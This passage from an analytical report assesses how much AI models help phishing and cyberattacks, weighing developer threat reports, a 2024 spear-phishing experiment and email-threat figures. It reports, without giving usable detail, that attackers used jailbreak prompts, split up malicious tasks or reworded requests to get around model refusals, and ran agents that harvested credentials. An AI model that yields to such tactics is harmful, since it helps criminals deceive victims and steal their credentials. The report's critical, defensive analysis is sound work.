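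Google called this "credential harvesting", a term it had also used for COINBAIT's fake exchange pages. COINBAIT worked only if people believed a page and typed something into it, whereas these agents scanned systems for vulnerabilities and collected the credentials they could reach. Neither Riley nor ITPro mentions a lure. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) mentions phishing messages only as one of the things attackers have long used AI for.

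Anthropic found something similar among suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. After breaching a software provider, one of them copied more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. GTG-20006 obtained the same kind of tokens through device code phishing, but the affiliate took them from the provider's systems and didn't need to trick the customers' employees. Another affiliate registered a domain that imitated the French national police. Anthropic believes the domain was branding for a shop that sold stolen payment-card records, although it looks like a phishing site.

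According to Riley, Google also said in September that it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. This fits Anthropic's account of GTG-20006, whose operators chose whom to attack and kept adjusting the workflows. Google's November edition, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, opens by describing a move from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several agents. That claim is about cyberattacks in general and does not show that phishing has become autonomous.

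## How much the models helped

Uplift is how much more a threat actor achieves with a model than without it. Measuring uplift requires a comparison, such as one group's phishing before and after it began using a model. The developers rarely have such a comparison, so they mostly judge uplift from what users asked for and what the model gave them. Their judgements have become stronger since 2024, but the judgements don't all address the same question.

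### The developers' verdicts

In February 2024, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cybersecurity tasks beyond those of publicly available tools that don't use AI. It based this conclusion on earlier tests with outside security experts, and thought the activity of the five state-linked groups it had just banned was consistent with those tests. The conclusion is about cybersecurity tasks in general, and OpenAI gave no separate finding for phishing.

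Google's January 2025 study examined how government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries used Gemini. Google found that AI gave them no new capabilities but let them "move faster and at higher volume", much as ready-made hacking toolkits such as Metasploit already did.

Google's evidence included failed requests. Some users pasted in jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) that they had found online, but Gemini refused to write the malware they wanted. One group asked for code to knock websites offline and gave up after a refusal. Others failed to get help with stealing data from the Chrome browser or bypassing Google's account verification.

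These failures are less reassuring about phishing than about malware, because Gemini helped with common tasks such as creating and summarising content, and a phisher needs little else to write a lure. During the same period, APT42 used Gemini to tailor material to an American defence organisation and asked it for translations in fluent English.

In October 2025, OpenAI came to a similar conclusion about the users linked to UTA0388. It said they wanted "incremental efficiency" in work they were already doing, and that the likely benefits were fewer language errors, faster coding and quicker fixes when something failed.

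A month later, Google reported that attackers were using AI for more than productivity gains. Its main evidence was malware that queries a model while running. The Russian group APT28 had used one such program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. It was disguised as an image generator and used a model to generate commands for collecting the victim's documents. Another program, PROMPTFLUX, used Gemini to rewrite its own code to avoid detection, but it was still in development and could not yet compromise a device.

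Neither program changed how attackers deceive people. The same report describes a suspected Chinese actor who used Gemini to research phishing techniques, and Google grouped that case with its January findings about productivity. The shift Google announced in November was therefore mostly in malware.

Anthropic gave the strongest verdict in September 2026, when it argued that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. It defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks for gains in speed, scale and depth. None of its cyber cases depended on an entirely novel technique, but AI changed the economics of attacks by making it worthwhile to pursue targets that were barely worth attacking before.

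Anthropic's figures on speed, such as breaches completed in two to three hours, come largely from intrusions that began with stolen credentials or software flaws. Its main evidence on phishing is the automated workflows of the group GTG-20006. Anthropic says automation made the group faster, but doesn't say how long the same work took before.

### Cheaper without being new

Many of these conclusions are compatible. Suppose a group sends 50 tailored emails a week, then starts using a model and sends 500. The group has gained no novel capability, so Google's January 2025 finding would still hold. But ten times as many people now have to spot a phishing email, which Anthropic would count as a large gain in scale.

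Novelty is a poor measure of uplift in phishing because the established techniques already work. A security team that hears "no novel capabilities" can reasonably conclude that its defences address the right kinds of attack, but not that the number of attacks will stay the same.

"Incremental" help is still considerably less than a collapsed labour gap. Models improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, and users went from asking a chatbot for drafts to having agents run servers and send mail. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, which would make the models' help look larger than it is for a typical user. The published evidence can't separate these effects. Microsoft took a middle position in April 2026, writing that AI was reducing friction at every stage of an attack but that a human was typically still involved.

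Using a model can also set an attacker back. Temp.Zagros, an Iranian group that relies on phishing emails, asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's campaign more broadly.

### Phishing in 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a larger set of users in Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a MITRE catalogue of attack techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

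Malware development appeared in 560 accounts, or about two thirds, and disguising files or code to avoid detection was almost as common. Between the first and second halves of the year, the researchers found that phishing fell 8.6 percent and the broader category that includes malware development fell 12 percent. Activity that normally follows a break-in increased; for example, listing the accounts on a network rose 8.9 percent.

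Guru and colleagues don't say whether the 8.6 percent is a relative change or a fall in percentage points, and they don't give the underlying numbers. In an invented example, the first half of the year has 300 accounts, of which 120 (40 percent) involve phishing, and the second half has 500. Phishing's share would drop to 31.4 percent (157 accounts) if the fall were in percentage points, or to about 36.6 percent (183 accounts) if it were relative. In both cases, the number of phishing accounts would rise even though their share fell.

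A third reading is that the researchers compared raw counts of observations, in which case phishing did become less frequent in their data. Even that would be weak evidence about phishing in general, because the 832 accounts are a subset that Anthropic selected for having enough information to map their techniques. ATT&CK also lists some preparation for phishing, such as researching victims and registering domains, under other headings.

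The study also scores each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent between the two halves of the year, although Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Because the model's contribution is only one part of the score, the rise doesn't show that models were helping each user more.

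Spear-phishing was about as common among the highest-risk actors as among the lowest-risk ones, so a request for phishing help is weak evidence of how dangerous the user is. Hands-on work inside a network, especially moving from one computer to another, distinguished the high-risk accounts. Phishing can still do harm in capable hands. GTG-20006, for example, used it as its main way into cloud email accounts.

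### Where the 54 percent click rate comes from

Microsoft has published figures that seem to measure uplift in phishing directly. In a summary of its 2025 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft gave a click rate of 54 percent for "AI-automated phishing emails" and 12 percent for standard attempts. The click rate is the share of recipients who follow the link. In April 2026, Microsoft presented the same figures as something "we are seeing" when attackers use AI, and called the difference a 450 percent increase. (In fact, 54 is 4.5 times 12, which makes it a 350 percent increase.)

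Microsoft's two click rates almost certainly come from an experiment with 101 volunteers, though readers would naturally take them for measurements of real attacks on its customers. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reported both rates and also called its emails "AI-automated". It estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, a figure that PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* also quotes from Microsoft's report. Microsoft is very unlikely to have arrived at all three numbers independently.

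The researchers recruited people in and around universities and offered them a five-dollar gift card or donation. Participants stated their affiliation and field, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25:

| Email | Click rate | Clicks per 1,000 messages at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam email that mentioned a research seminar | 12% | 120 |
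| One email written by human experts for the whole group | 54% | 540 |
| Separate email for each person, researched and written by AI | 54% | 540 |
| The same AI process, with a person able to make corrections | 56% | 560 |

Per 1,000 messages, the AI emails and the experts' email would each get 420 more clicks than the spam. The gap therefore shows the value of a well-chosen lure, whoever writes it. Microsoft compared AI only with spam, which makes the whole gap look like the model's contribution.

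The experts' email was a general invitation for students from any discipline to join a research project, which suited nearly everyone in the group. The AI system used GPT-4o to search the web for information about each participant and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a message based on the results. Around 40 percent of the people in the AI groups who explained their reaction said that personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20 percent in the expert group. However, the two kinds of email drew the same share of clicks.

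The model's clearest advantage was cost. The researchers took about 34 minutes per person to research four targets and write the emails by hand, while the automated process cost about four cents per email. For 1,000 people, that is roughly 560 hours of work against $40, not counting the cost of building the system. The saving depends on the audience. An attacker can write one good email and send it to 1,000 students, but Heiding and colleagues expect that approach to fail with a larger and more varied group, where cheap individual research would help most.

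The groups were small. In a group of 25, 12 percent is three people and 54 percent is thirteen or fourteen. The difference between spam and the better emails is convincing, but the tie between AI and the experts is much less certain, because by the usual statistical margin either could be better by about 25 percentage points. The researchers counted clicks on a link to a survey, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have typed in a password.

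The result is also old by the standards of AI. Earlier studies had found that models needed human help to match experts, but by late 2024 they no longer did. Models released since then may do better than 54 percent.

### Evidence from real email

In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks, in which a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money. Most were low-effort, generic messages. It is odd that so many criminals still sent these if tailored emails cost four cents and work 4.5 times as well. Criminals may have been slow to change, or the advantage of tailoring may be smaller outside a university experiment. Some may also send a generic opening message and tailor only their emails to people who reply.

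Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated campaign that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Ordinary bulk-mailing software can send that many messages without a language model.

Tycoon2FA, a subscription phishing service for criminals, generated tens of millions of emails a month. At its peak, it accounted for about 62 percent of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked. Microsoft attributes its reach to a division of labour, with separate services for templates, servers, sending and selling access. Microsoft seized 330 of its domains in early 2026, and several major phishing techniques then declined through the second quarter, partly as a result. Access to shared infrastructure can therefore greatly affect the amount of phishing, whatever models attackers use.

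Microsoft (2025) found that ransomware groups were continuing to move away from phishing as their main way of gaining access, and were increasingly using phone calls and fake technical support to obtain or reset credentials.

None of these figures separates messages written with AI from the rest, so they can't confirm or replace the 54 percent.

### What the safeguards stopped

Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from GTG-30006, an Iranian actor building a phishing portal and malware, but refused less consistently when the actor divided up the work. OpenAI and Google also describe refusals. A refusal shows only that one request failed, and the user may still rephrase it, try another company's model or do the work by hand.

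In the 2024 experiment, most models refused when asked explicitly for a phishing email, but Heiding and colleagues got around most of these refusals with simple rewording. Stricter refusals would also block people writing ordinary business emails.

Models can also help people who receive phishing messages. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers were using it for scams, and said that people used it to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month. If both statements count the same kind of use, scammers used it at least several hundred thousand times a month.

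OpenAI does not explain how it made the estimate, and "up to" makes three the most favourable figure. The company can also count people checking suspicious texts more easily than scammers asking for translations, because the scammers have a reason to hide their purpose. The two uses do not balance each other either, since checking a message protects perhaps one victim, while a scammer can send one translated message to thousands of people.

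The 2024 experiment gives more direct evidence that models can help defend against phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 percent of 363 phishing emails as suspicious. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. An email service handling millions of messages would need a much larger test before relying on that result.

### Checking the developers' verdicts

The developers are judging how much their own models helped attackers, and they don't publish enough information for anyone else to repeat the assessment. They don't compare the attackers with similar ones working without AI. They also don't say how many accounts they investigated for phishing or how many phishing requests their models answered. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a different selection of cases would have changed OpenAI's conclusion that the help was incremental or Anthropic's that it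 was large.

Outside investigators have confirmed some of the cases. Volexity and Proofpoint documented the campaigns of the group behind OpenAI's Chinese-language accounts, and Microsoft observed attacks that closely match Anthropic's description of GTG-20006. These findings are good evidence that the developers caught real attackers and described their targets correctly.

Security firms' findings are much stronger evidence that a phishing campaign took place than that AI helped the attackers. A firm that finds a phishing email can show that somebody sent it, but not how long it took to write or whether the sender could have written it without a model. In OpenAI's Korean-language case, the accounts overlapped with a campaign that Trellix had described, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious programs used in it. Trellix's findings therefore confirmed the campaign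 without showing that AI had helped make those programs.

Outside evidence suggests that AI may have made some of an attacker's work worse. Volexity suspects that automation produced UTA0388's strange emails in mixed languages. If it did, the group may have sent more emails of lower quality. Nobody has published the reply rates that would show whether the attackers benefited overall.

A better test would follow one group over time, comparing how many messages it sent and how many people responded before and after it adopted a model. Google and Microsoft could try this, since they see both real phishing emails and some groups' use of their AI products. Another test would check whether a group's phishing became slower or clumsier after the developer banned its accounts. That result would be hard to interpret, because the group might have moved to another company's model or one running on its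 own computers.
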